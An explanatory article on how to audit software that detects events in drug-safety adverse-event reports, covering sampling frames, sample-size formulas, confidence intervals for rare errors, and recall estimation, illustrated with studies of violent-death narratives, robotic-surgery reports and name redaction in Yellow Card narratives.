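# Checking automated event detection in adverse-event reports: how to sample for ground truth and how much human review is enough

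## Adverse-event reports, automated detection and the arithmetic of a sample

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines and vaccines for harm, especially after they go on sale. It relies on adverse-event reports, which record that a patient had an unwanted medical occurrence after using a drug, vaccine or device, whether or not the product caused it. Drug companies, regulators and national safety centres receive more of these reports than their staff can read closely, so they use software to find those in which a particular event, such as a seizure or liver injury, occurred. To estimate how many mistakes the software makes, experts read a sample of the reports and compare their judgements with its output. The sample size they need can be calculated with fairly simple arithmetic, and it depends on which mistakes they want to count.

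### What a report holds, and how many there are

A report contains information on a patient, one or more adverse events and the products the patient had taken. Some of this is in structured fields and some is in free text, as *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* describes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes files with separate entries for demographics, drugs, reactions, outcomes and the source of the report. Staff or software also translate the events into terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that "convulsion" and "had a fit" can get the same code.

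Many fields in adverse-event reports are left empty. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines and found the patient's age in 60.4% of the remaining reports in FAERS, the FDA's database for drugs and biologics, and the patient's sex in only 53.8%. Readers often have to go to the narrative to learn what happened.

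The term "adverse event" is broader than "adverse drug reaction", which Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reserve for harm that the product is at least reasonably suspected of causing. Deciding whether a patient had a seizure is easier than also deciding whether the drug caused it, so auditors should decide beforehand which judgment they need from experts. From here on, the task is only to detect the event.

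In the United States, consumers and health professionals can report adverse events directly to the FDA, and manufacturers send in the rest. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, a manufacturer's report counts as expedited if the outcome was serious and the product's label does not yet describe the event. Other countries run their own systems, and more than 160 of them belong to the World Health Organization programme whose reports go into VigiBase, a global database maintained by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden.

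At the end of 2025, VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports and FAERS 26.3 million, by Panajotovikj and Mestres's count, and roughly 40% of the VigiBase reports had arrived in the previous five years. Yearly intake is a better guide to the workload than these totals. The FDA receives more than 2 million reports of adverse events and medication errors a year, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). When the FDA launched a single replacement for seven of its databases in March 2026, it put their combined intake at about 6 million reports a year, including reports on devices, food and tobacco. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives nearly 1.8 million reports on marketed medicines in one year for EudraVigilance, the European Union's database.

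As a rough illustration, if a trained reader takes ten minutes per report, two million reports would take about 333,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 185 people. A regulator could perhaps hire that many, but the software saves no reading if experts have to read every report to check it.

### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector is the keyword rule. A person lists words and patterns ("seizure", "convuls-") and exceptions, such as a preceding "no" or "denies", and the program flags every narrative that matches. Its failures are easy to explain afterwards. For example, it can miss a misspelled word or flag a narrative because of a sentence about the patient's brother.

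A trained classifier instead learns from thousands of reports that people have labeled as containing the event or not. A program adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The classifier then gives each new report a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the threshold above which a report is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true events but also produces more false alarms, so the error rates depend on both the classifier and the threshold.

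Large language models are trained on vast amounts of general text. The user gives one an instruction in ordinary words, possibly with a few worked examples, and asks for a restricted answer such as yes or no. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of such models in drug safety and found them more consistent at extracting and classifying information than at open-ended clinical reasoning. In studies of drug interactions and safety signals, high recall often came with many false alarms. The reviewers also list sensitivity to the wording of the instruction as a recurring weakness. An audit therefore tests the instruction as well as the model, and the measured error rates may no longer hold after someone rewrites the instruction.

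*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), notes that organisations use rule-based methods more widely than newer statistical ones for the common task of finding duplicate reports, although the rules perform less well. The kind of detector makes little difference to the arithmetic of an audit, because each one either flags a report or leaves it unflagged, and an expert can agree or disagree with that result.

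### What counts as one decision

Reviewers have to choose a unit of assessment before they can count errors. The unit may be the whole report (does it describe a seizure?), a single mention in the text (does this phrase describe a seizure the patient actually had?) or a coded field (is this MedDRA term correct?).

The choice changes the numbers considerably. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that only 37.3% of FAERS reports list a single adverse event, and in VAERS, the American vaccine database, 25.9% list six or more. If software fills in four coded fields per report and gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 3.9% of reports contain at least one wrong field. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though a reviewer would send back about one report in 25.

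An auditor who draws 100 reports and checks four fields in each makes 400 judgements, but they may not be independent, because a confusing narrative tends to cause errors in several fields at once. Standard sample-size formulas assume independent draws, so they overstate the precision of the estimate when the auditor samples reports but counts fields. The example below uses the report as the unit throughout.

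### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical safety centre has 100,000 reports on file. The event it is looking for is present in 2,000 of them, a prevalence of 2%. Its software flags 2,500 reports, of which 1,800 contain the event, and misses the other 200 that contain it.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 97,300 | 97,500 |
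| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged reports that contain the event, here 1,800 of 2,500, or 72%. Recall is the share of reports with the event that the software flags, 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged reports that contain the event, 200 of 97,500, or about 0.2%. The overall error rate is the share of all reports that the software classifies wrongly, 700 false alarms plus 200 misses out of 100,000, or 0.9%.

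That last figure is close to useless, although it sounds excellent. A program that flagged nothing would have an error rate of only 2%, because it would be wrong on the 2,000 reports with the event and right on the other 98,000. Programs with the same error rate can also perform very differently. A second program that flags only 1,100 reports, all correctly, and misses 900 makes as many errors in 100,000 as the centre's own software, but its recall is 55%. The difference matters for drug safety because a false alarm takes a reader a few minutes, while a miss can leave a pattern of harm unnoticed.

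Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the software stays the same. The centre's software wrongly flags 700 of the 98,000 reports without the event, about 0.7%. If it has the same false-alarm rate and the same 90% recall for a rarer event that occurs in 200 of 100,000 reports, it finds 180 true cases and raises about 713 false alarms. Precision drops from 72% to 20%. Precision measured on a test set rich in true events is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use.

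In practice, the centre doesn't have the whole table. It knows the row totals, 2,500 and 97,500, because the software produces them. It doesn't know the column totals, which depend on the experts' judgement. That judgement is the reference standard, or ground truth, though it can also be wrong. Precision and the false omission rate are each calculated within one row, so the centre can estimate them by sampling reports from that row. Recall is calculated within a column, and the centre has no set of all the reports that truly contain the event to sample from.

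The missed events are also rare among the 97,500 reports the detector did not flag. A false omission rate of 1% instead of 0.2% would still look small, but it would mean 975 missed events and lower recall from 90% to 65%.

### Drawing the sample

An auditor can generalize from a sample only to the list it was drawn from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. EudraVigilance holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases. The European Medicines Agency explains that one case may contain an initial report and several follow-ups. If the auditor samples reports, a case with five reports is five times as likely to be selected as a case with one. Duplicates also raise a case's chance of selection. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed apparent duplicates from FAERS data, which reduced the count from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. They note that matching reports by content can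 discard genuine reports and miss real duplicates.

Once the list exists, the auditor numbers the reports and uses a random-number generator to choose among them, so that every report has the same known chance of selection. Taking last month's reports, or the ones a colleague remembers as tricky, does not give every report that chance. Reporting habits shift over time. In FAERS reports from the Americas, the share involving medication errors and similar product-use problems rose from 1.4% before 2015 to 5.1% since. Reports also differ by source. Consumers write 53.4% of FAERS reports, while physicians write 70.5% of those in JADER, the Japanese database, and software that handles one group's writing well may well do worse on the other's. A random draw from the full list includes all these kinds of report in roughly their true proportions, but it cannot include anything missing from the list.

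Two auditors who each draw 400 reports at random will usually find somewhat different error rates by chance. A confidence interval shows how large this chance variation is likely to be. It is a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. The interval does not account for errors caused by a biased list of reports or a careless expert.

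### Where 385 comes from

Suppose the true share of some kind of report is p, and an auditor draws n reports. The share in the sample will scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is reasonably large and p is not extreme, the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Call that multiplier z. If the auditor wants the margin of error to be d, then z√(p(1 − p)/n) must equal d, and squaring and rearranging gives

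n = z²p(1 − p)/d².

The formula requires a value for p, which is what the auditor wants to find out. Auditors usually assume p = 0.5. The product p(1 − p) is largest there, at 0.25, so a sample big enough for that case is big enough for any other. With z = 1.96 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, which rounds up to the 385 found in many audit plans. Because d is squared, halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 roughly quadruples the sample, to 1,537 reports.

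The size of the list does not appear in the formula at all, which surprises people. It matters only when the sample is a noticeable fraction of the list, because then the reports already read leave less to be uncertain about. The finite-population correction allows for this. If n₀ is the first answer and N the number of reports on the list, the corrected size is

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N).

The finite population correction reduces the required sample from 385 to 383 for the centre's 100,000 reports and makes no difference for VigiBase's 42.4 million. It reduces the sample substantially only for the 2,500 flagged reports, to 334. These calculations don't support the rule of thumb that one should check "10% of the reports". Under that rule, one would check 10,000 reports from the centre's file but only 50 from a file of 500, for which the formula gives 218.

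Reviewing 385 reports at ten minutes each takes 64 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which measure the 5-point margin applies to. The margin is reasonable for precision. An auditor who expects precision near 72% can put p = 0.72 into the formula and, after the finite population correction, needs 276 of the 2,500 flagged reports to estimate it to within 5 points.

A margin of 5 points is far too wide for missed events. The centre's false omission rate is 0.2%, and an estimate of 0.2% plus or minus 5 points would be too imprecise to distinguish good software from very bad software. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of a point, the auditor would have to read about 7,100 unflagged reports, which would take some 1,200 hours. A plain random sample of 385 from the whole file would contain, on average, fewer than eight reports with the event and fewer than one that the software missed,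 and 46% of such samples would contain no missed events. Recall would be estimated from those seven or eight reports, which are far too few for a useful estimate.

### Intervals for rare errors

The same rarity makes the textbook interval unreliable. The simple normal interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the sample size. If the auditor reads 385 reports from the whole file and finds three errors of either kind, an observed rate of 0.78%, the formula gives a range from −0.1% to 1.7%. A negative error rate is impossible, and it reflects two faults in the formula. The normal curve is symmetrical, whereas counts of rare errors are skewed, with a floor at zero and a tail running upward. The formula also estimates the scatter from the observed rate itself, so a sample that happens to contain few errors produces a narrow interval as well as a low estimate.

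The centre's software has a true overall error rate of 0.9%. In samples of 385, the nominal 95% interval includes that rate only about 86% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from samples with no errors or just one, where the whole interval lies below the true rate. An auditor relying on the interval would be wrong nearly three times as often as the nominal 5%, mostly by underestimating the error rate.

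The Wilson interval, after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps the normal curve but turns the question round. It goes through the possible true rates p and keeps each one for which the observed share lies within z standard deviations, computing the standard deviation from that candidate p and not from the sample. The limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

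The term z²/2n shifts the middle of the interval away from zero, and the limits always stay between 0 and 1. For three errors in 385, the interval is 0.27% to 2.27%.

Clopper and Pearson's interval uses the exact binomial probabilities of the count instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a sample would show three errors or fewer 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would show three or more 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 0.16% to 2.26%. Under random sampling, the method gives an interval that contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, but the interval is often wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is usually narrower and its coverage is close to 95% on average, though it can fall below that for some rates. In the centre's case, both intervals contain the true rate of 0.9% in about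 97.5% of samples.

All these intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% of the risk at each end. Someone checking drug-safety software is usually concerned only that its error rate might be higher than it looks, so they can put the whole 5% at the upper end. This gives a one-sided 95% bound, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 wherever the calculation relies on the normal curve. The choice of method matters most when the experts find no errors. The simple normal interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, which would mean the software makes no errors, while the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals still allow for errors that the sample missed.

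## A keyword search checked on 250 flagged and 250 unflagged records

In *Psychosocial and pandemic-related circumstances of suicide deaths in 2020*, Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2024) had people read 250 records that a keyword search had not flagged, and the readers found none that it should have flagged. The records come from the National Violent Death Reporting System, in which US states collect information on suicides and other violent deaths. These are death-surveillance records, not adverse-event reports, but the study is included here because many auditors use the same design, reading samples of flagged and unflagged records by hand, and because the team reported its counts in full.

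### The search and its readers

Trained staff write a narrative of each death, summarising what the coroner or medical examiner and the police found. The team searched the 2020 narratives of suicides and deaths of undetermined intent for cases in which the pandemic had played a part. A narrative counted only if it explicitly linked distress, an event or behaviour in the person's life to the pandemic. "COVID: negative" alone did not count, and neither did a job lost in April 2020 unless the narrative linked it to the pandemic.

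The first list had 21 words and phrases, such as "covid" and "lockdowns", and matched 2,876 narratives. Staff had also coded some deaths as involving exposure to a disaster, a category that included the pandemic from November 2020. The team read the 94 narratives that had this code but no keyword and found six that met the definition. Reviewers of drug-safety databases can look for missed cases in the same way, by reading reports where a coded field and the narrative disagree.

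The team then used text-analysis software to find related terms, including "distance learning", which brought in 25 more narratives. Finally, the team listed phrases such as "covid: no" that should not count on their own. The finished search flagged 2,502 of 35,861 narratives, about 7%, and left 33,359 unflagged.

Three annotators began with a pilot of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged narratives, drawn at random. Their agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. When about half the records are positive, two people labelling at random disagree about half the time, so an alpha of 0.90 means that roughly one pair of labels in twenty differed. The team considered this good enough to have two annotators label each of the remaining 400 narratives and settle disagreements by discussion. If all three read the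 whole pilot, the 500 records took 1,100 readings, more than twice what an auditor would budget for at one reading per record.

Double labelling catches one reader's slips but not a mistake that both readers make. The annotators worked independently, but the article does not describe them as blind to the search result. Hiding the result would have helped only partly, since anyone who sees the word "covid" in a narrative can guess that the search flagged it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers validate document searches, argues that if assessors know or can guess the earlier coding, nobody can bound the resulting error. The calculations below treat the annotators' final labels as correct.

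### Nineteen false alarms and no misses

Among the 250 flagged narratives, the annotators found 19 false positives. Precision was therefore 231 out of 250, or 92.4%, with a Wilson interval from about 88% to 95%. At that rate, about 2,310 of all 2,502 flagged narratives were correctly flagged, with a range from about 2,210 to 2,380. The team reported that 7% of narratives described pandemic-related circumstances, but that figure counts every flagged narrative, including the roughly 190 that are probably false positives.

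A random sample of 500 from the whole file would have contained only about 35 flagged narratives, too few for a useful estimate of precision. Drawing 250 from each group provides enough flagged narratives but covers the unflagged group thinly. Each flagged narrative in the sample represents ten in the file, while each unflagged one represents 133. If the annotators had found a single miss, the team would have estimated about 133 misses in the file, and estimated recall would have dropped from 100% to 95%.

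The review found no missed cases in the 250 unflagged records, so the team reported a negative predictive value of 1.0. This is the share of unflagged records that lack the event, or one minus the false omission rate. The team added that zero misses in a sample of 250 could easily happen by chance when cases are rare.

The size of that chance is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the unflagged records are misses. One random record is not a miss with probability 1 − q, and n random records contain no misses with probability (1 − q)^n. If q were 5%, a clean sample of 250 would turn up about three times in a million, so an auditor who gets one can dismiss that rate. If q were 0.2%, a clean sample would turn up 61% of the time, and the auditor can't dismiss it. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up exactly 5% of the time. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05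 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 250 records, the bound is 1.19%. A shortcut is to approximate q as 3/n, here 1.2%, because the natural logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, published by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 in which nobody had the side effect. At 30, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, so the shortcut is conservative.

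An auditor can change the confidence level by replacing the 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out this advantage over the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound for 250 clean records is 1.8%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 1.5%, so two auditors with the same clean sample can both write "95%" and report different limits.

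The formula also assumes that the readers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 80%, the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 1.5%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allowed for imperfect reviewers in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, which checked records of AI systems working on test tasks. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, perfect reviewers would need 59 clean records, and reviewers who catch 80% of flaws would need about 75.

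Mezuk's team looked for misses that their random sample might have passed over. They drew 100 unflagged narratives with phrases close to the keywords, such as "a bout with a virus", and 100 with features common among flagged narratives, including a death between March and May, a long text and a code for financial problems. They found two misses among these 200 and calculated a negative predictive value of 0.99. That figure describes only the 200 narratives. To extend it to the whole file, the team would have had to weight each group by its size and sample the remaining records as well. If they guessed correctly where misses are most likely, the miss rate among the other unflagged records should be below 1%.

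They also fitted a Bayesian model to the clean sample and again got 0.99, with an interval from 0.98 to 0.99. Such a model starts from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each rate is before anyone reads a record. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, would have given an interval from 0.985 to almost 1, so the team's prior presumably assumed some misses. Neither estimate is a good measure of how well the search works, because a negative predictive value, like the overall error rate, looks excellent whenever the event is rare.

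Recall is more informative, and the published counts give a rough lower bound for it. A false omission rate of 1.19% among the 33,359 unflagged narratives would mean about 400 missed cases. With about 2,310 true cases among the flagged narratives, recall would then be 85%.

### From a miss rate to recall

Finding no misses in a sample of 250 unflagged reports gives the safety centre a much weaker bound on recall, because it has 39 unflagged reports for every flagged one, compared with 13 in the violent-death study. Suppose its staff find 1,800 true events by reading all 2,500 flagged reports in their normal work, then find no misses in 250 random unflagged reports. The upper bound is again 1.19%, which allows about 1,160 misses among the 97,500 unflagged reports. Recall could be as low as 1,800 / (1,800 + 1,160), or 61%.

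The centre's actual recall is 90%, with 200 missed events. A sample of 250 unflagged records has a 60% chance of containing none of them, so finding none is unsurprising. That result is also compatible with software that misses almost six times as many events.

An auditor can also work backward from a target recall to the sample size. If the staff have found T true events and want to show recall of at least R, they can allow at most T(1 − R)/R misses. For 1,800 events and a target of 90%, this is 200 misses, or 0.205% of the unflagged reports. A sample of n unflagged reports with no missed events rules out a higher rate with 95% confidence if (1 − 0.00205)^n is at most 0.05, which requires about 1,460 reports. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 243 hours.

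| Unflagged reports read, no misses found | Upper bound on false omission rate | Possible misses among 97,500 | Recall is at least | Chance of a clean sample if 200 events are missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 1,161 | 61% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 582 | 76% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 292 | 86% | 13% |
| 1,460 | 0.21% | 200 | 90% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 97 | 95% | 0.2% |

The centre's software, with a true recall of 90%, would pass the 1,460-report test only one time in twenty. On average, a sample of that size would contain three of its misses. This failure rate is intended, because a test with 95% confidence must reject software exactly at the limit in 95% of samples. Better software would also fail often. If the 1,800 events found were 95% of the total, the sample would contain no misses 24% of the time, and even at 99% recall it would contain none only 76% of the time. A centre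 that expects its software to be only slightly better than the target should plan a larger sample and allow some misses.

Lawyers do the same conversion when they have to show that a search of a company's files has not missed relevant documents. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, published by ACEDS, a trade body for specialists in this work, uses the target recall to calculate the largest tolerable number of missed documents, then converts that number into a maximum miss rate and a sample size. Its worked example allows up to seven misses in a sample of 1,078 documents, which keeps the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.33%.

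The 61% floor depends on knowing how many of the flagged reports are true events. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the retrieved documents too, because a sample of only the unreviewed ones can overestimate recall. If the centre counted all 2,500 flagged reports as true events, it would calculate a floor of 68%. If it read 250 flagged reports and found 180 correct, as it would on average, the number of true events among all the flagged reports could be as low as about 1,650. That figure and the limit on misses can each be wrong, so to keep 95% confidence overall, the centre can allow each a 2.5% risk of error. The limit on misses then rises to about 1,430, and the recall floor drops to 54%.

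These calculations are still needed with a standard sample size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate the miss rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide for the safety centre's missed events, but if a sample of 2,399 contained no missed events, it would support a recall of at least 94% by the zero-error formula. The same result from a much larger unflagged pile would support a much lower minimum recall.

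In a US federal case that the law firm Sidley summarises, one side read almost 2,400 documents that its search had not retrieved and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the roughly 660,000 unretrieved documents would include about 530 relevant ones, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1,730. The special master, an outside expert who oversaw the exchange of documents, warned that the rate might be misleading because the pile contained so many irrelevant documents. The sample had included none of the 28 documents that an additional search later found. In the same way, if the safety centre added 100,000 reports that could not contain the event, its false omission rate would fall by half while its recall stayed at 90%.

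The bound also holds only if the auditor tests once. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a routine in which reviewers sample the unread documents. If the sample contains anything relevant, they retrain the software on it and sample again, until a sample contains nothing relevant. The equivalent for a keyword search is to add the missed word to the list and draw a new sample. Software that stayed at 90% recall would have a 5% chance of passing the 1,460-report test on any one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

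### Robotic-surgery reports without an error rate

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, applied similar methods to actual adverse-event reports. They searched almost 3 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports on medical devices, for the names of surgical robots and their manufacturers. After removing duplicates, they had 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. Their software analyzed the narratives using dictionaries of complications, operations, instruments and malfunctions, along with grammatical rules and a negation detector. It sorted the reports by type of surgery and malfunction and identified operations that surgeons had interrupted, postponed or finished without the robot. The team also identified 160 injuries in reports that the sender had filed under "Malfunction" or "Other".

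People then reviewed the software's results "for accuracy and validity". The journal version of *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) adds that they did this after each step. Neither version gives the number of reports the reviewers read or errors they found. The classification was close to human work with software assistance if they read all 10,624 reports, but they could have missed many errors if they read only a few dozen.

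The team also classified the causes of deaths and injuries by hand, and these counts changed between the two versions. The 2015 table listed 64 deaths during the procedure and 15 after it, and the 2016 table reversed these two numbers. The number of deaths attributed to inherent risks and complications rose from 19 to 43 out of 86. The reversal may be just a typing error, but it is a reason to want the counts from the manual check of the software as well.

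Both versions contain many confidence intervals, but none reflects the software's errors. For example, gynaecology accounts for 30.1% of the reports, with an interval from 29.2% to 31.0%. The 2015 appendix gives the formula for a simple normal interval, which treats every report's classification as correct and describes only how much a proportion would vary if the reports were a random sample from a larger population of events.

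Fairly small errors in the software could put the true figure outside the calculated interval. The software counted 1,557 reports (14.7%) in which broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient, and the formula gives an interval of 14.0% to 15.3%. If the software had a precision of 95% and a recall of 90% for this kind of malfunction, the true number would be 1,557 × 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1,643 reports (15.5%).

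The limitations the team discusses are those of the database, mainly under-reporting. The malfunction rate they calculated from MAUDE was about one-sixth of the average in studies by individual hospitals. Compared with that gap, a software error of a few per cent matters little for the total number of malfunctions, but it matters more for the breakdown by type of malfunction and surgery, which the software produced.

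The software left 3,067 reports without any malfunction category. If the team had read a random 250 of these and found that none belonged in a category, they could have estimated that the software overlooked fewer than 40. This would have taken about a week. The original search for robot names is harder to check. Even if a random 250 of the other 2.9 million records included no missed reports, the search could still have missed up to about 35,000, more than three times the number it found. To support a claim of 90% recall, the team would need to check roughly 7,500 random records and find no missed reports, although a reader can check a device's name much faster than a narrative.

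*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, calls the study the most comprehensive source of adverse-event data on surgical robots. It repeats the rate of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures (95% interval 74.2 to 92.7). The interval does not account for any mistakes in finding the reports.

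## Uppsala Monitoring Centre: testing detectors of rare events

If a sample of unflagged reports contains no missed events, it gives only a lower bound on recall. To estimate recall, an auditor must collect reports that truly contain the event and count how many the software flags. The rarer the event, the harder these reports are to collect. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) examines this problem through three drug-safety studies connected with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The detectors are a set of rules that retrieves reports about pregnancy, a program that finds duplicate reports and a language model that masks people's names. Norén also helped lead the writing of the CIOMS report, which has a section on performance evaluation.

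The three researchers warn that a test set can make a detector look better than it is if the set contains an unrealistically high share of true events or lacks the difficult ones. Auditors run into both problems when they try to avoid reading thousands of reports.

### How many true events a test needs

Recall is a share of the true events, so n in the sample-size formula is the number of true events. If the auditor expects 90% recall and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 true events. At the safety centre, one report in 50 contains the event, so a random sample would need about 6,950 reports to yield 139 events on average. Reading them would take nearly 1,160 hours. An event ten times rarer would require about 69,500 reports.

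In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to label each word in a narrative as a name or not, so that names could be removed and organisations could share the narratives. They tested it on 5,042 narratives drawn at random from nearly 50,000 that they had kept out of training. The narratives came from the UK's Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects. Four annotators divided the 5,042 narratives among themselves and marked every name.

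Only 71 of the 5,042 narratives contained a name. The model found every part of every name in 58 of them, a recall of 82% (Wilson interval 71% to 89%). The team would have needed to annotate about 9,900 narratives to get 139 with names.

The model flagged 155 of the 179 words that were part of names, a word-level recall of 87%. It also flagged 127 other words, so its precision was 55%. Words from one narrative are no more independent than coded fields from one report, so 179 words may not be a better basis for recall than 71 narratives.

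The team also tested the model on 514 American hospital records from i2b2, a public de-identification challenge. Its recall there was 97.2% and its precision 98.7%. From those results alone, one would have expected the model to wrongly mask almost no words in the Yellow Card reports.

### Precision in an enriched test set

Enrichment means raising the share of true events in a test set, usually by adding reports that are likely to contain the event. The auditor gets 139 true events with far less reading, but the precision measured on such a set is too high. If R is recall, F the false positive rate (the share of event-free reports that the software flags) and p the prevalence, then

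precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all reports that the software flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all. For the centre's software, with F at 0.7%, precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.007), or 72%. In a test set where half the reports contain the event, the same software has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0036), or 99%.

| Share of test reports with the event | Precision of the centre's software | Precision if the false positive rate were 3% |
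|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 6% |
| 2% | 72% | 38% |
| 10% | 93% | 77% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% |

The two programs look almost equally good in the half-positive set, but in daily use the first would raise 700 false alarms and the second would raise 2,940.

The formula also explains part of the gap in precision between the two name-masking tests. Names made up 1.4% of the words in the hospital records and 0.07% in the Yellow Card narratives. With the same recall (97.2%) and false positive rate (0.019%) as on the hospital records, the model would have had a precision of about 78% on the Yellow Card narratives. The lower prevalence accounts for roughly half of the drop from 98.7% to 55%. The rest came from a higher false positive rate and a lower recall on the Yellow Card narratives.

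One remedy is to reweight the results by measuring R and F on the enriched set and putting the real prevalence into the formula. This requires a good estimate of prevalence and an even better one of F. Suppose the centre tests its software on 139 reports with the event and 139 without. The event-free half produces one false alarm on average, but 37% of the time it produces none, and the reweighted precision is then 100%. With two false alarms, it is 56%. Even if the auditor knew that recall was 90%, a test with no false alarms would be compatible with a precision as low as 46%. To estimate precision to within about 6 percentage points this way, the auditor would have to read about 6,800 event-free reports. Reading 276 randomly chosen flagged reports gives a slightly better estimate.

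Reweighting works better when negatives are plentiful and already labelled. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, ran a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. Their test set had 3,232 abnormal images and 23,176 normal ones, a prevalence of 12%. In each of 1,000 scoring rounds, they kept all the normal images and sampled one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. Precision at 90% recall was low for most of the 11 teams, although several methods were good at ranking abnormal images above normal ones.

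Another response is to give up on precision in such tests. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) instead recommends recall and balanced accuracy, along with the number of errors to expect at the real prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of event-free reports that the software leaves unflagged. Jaspers and colleagues object that it can overstate a system's usefulness, and the centre's figures support them. Balanced accuracy is 94.6% for the centre's software and 93.5% for the program with a 3% false positive rate, although the second program raises four times as many false alarms. The expected error counts would show this difference, so an auditor who reports balanced accuracy should include them.

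### Recall measured on the easy events

Enrichment can also inflate recall, because events that are easy for auditors to find tend to be easy for the software too. Suppose 2,000 of the centre's reports describe a seizure. Of these, 1,600 contain the word "seizure", and the software flags 1,560 of them. The other 400 describe the event in less obvious terms ("went stiff and would not answer"), and the software flags 240. Overall recall is 90%, but if an auditor collects test cases by searching for "seizure", measured recall is 97.5%. If the auditor takes the positives from the software's own flags, measured recall is 100% however many events the software misses.

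Meldau and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they trained a version of their model only on hospital records. Its recall fell from 97.7% on the hospital test to 66% on the Yellow Card narratives. In the narratives, it found 95% of the longer names but only 21% of name words with three characters or fewer, many of them initials. These short words made up 40% of the name words in the Yellow Card test, compared with about 11% in the hospital training records. Adding Yellow Card narratives to the training data raised recall on the short words to 75%.

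Reweighting can correct recall if the auditor knows what share of true events belongs to each group. In the centre's case, weighting the 97.5% recall by 80% and the 60% recall by 20% gives 90% again. But the auditor needs something like a random sample to learn those shares, unless every report had a known chance of selection that the weights can correct for. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of event that is missing from the test set.

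It helps to look for positives in ways that do not depend on the software, such as a deliberately loose search. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search for pregnancies in police narratives of road crashes. Specific terms such as "fetus" matched 5,416 narratives, and everyday ones such as "expecting" and "due date" added 1,424. Most uses of the everyday words have nothing to do with pregnancy, so a model then sorted the matches. A test set built this way would include some awkward cases but miss any that use neither kind of term. The project therefore has a separate stage to estimate how many cases the search missed.

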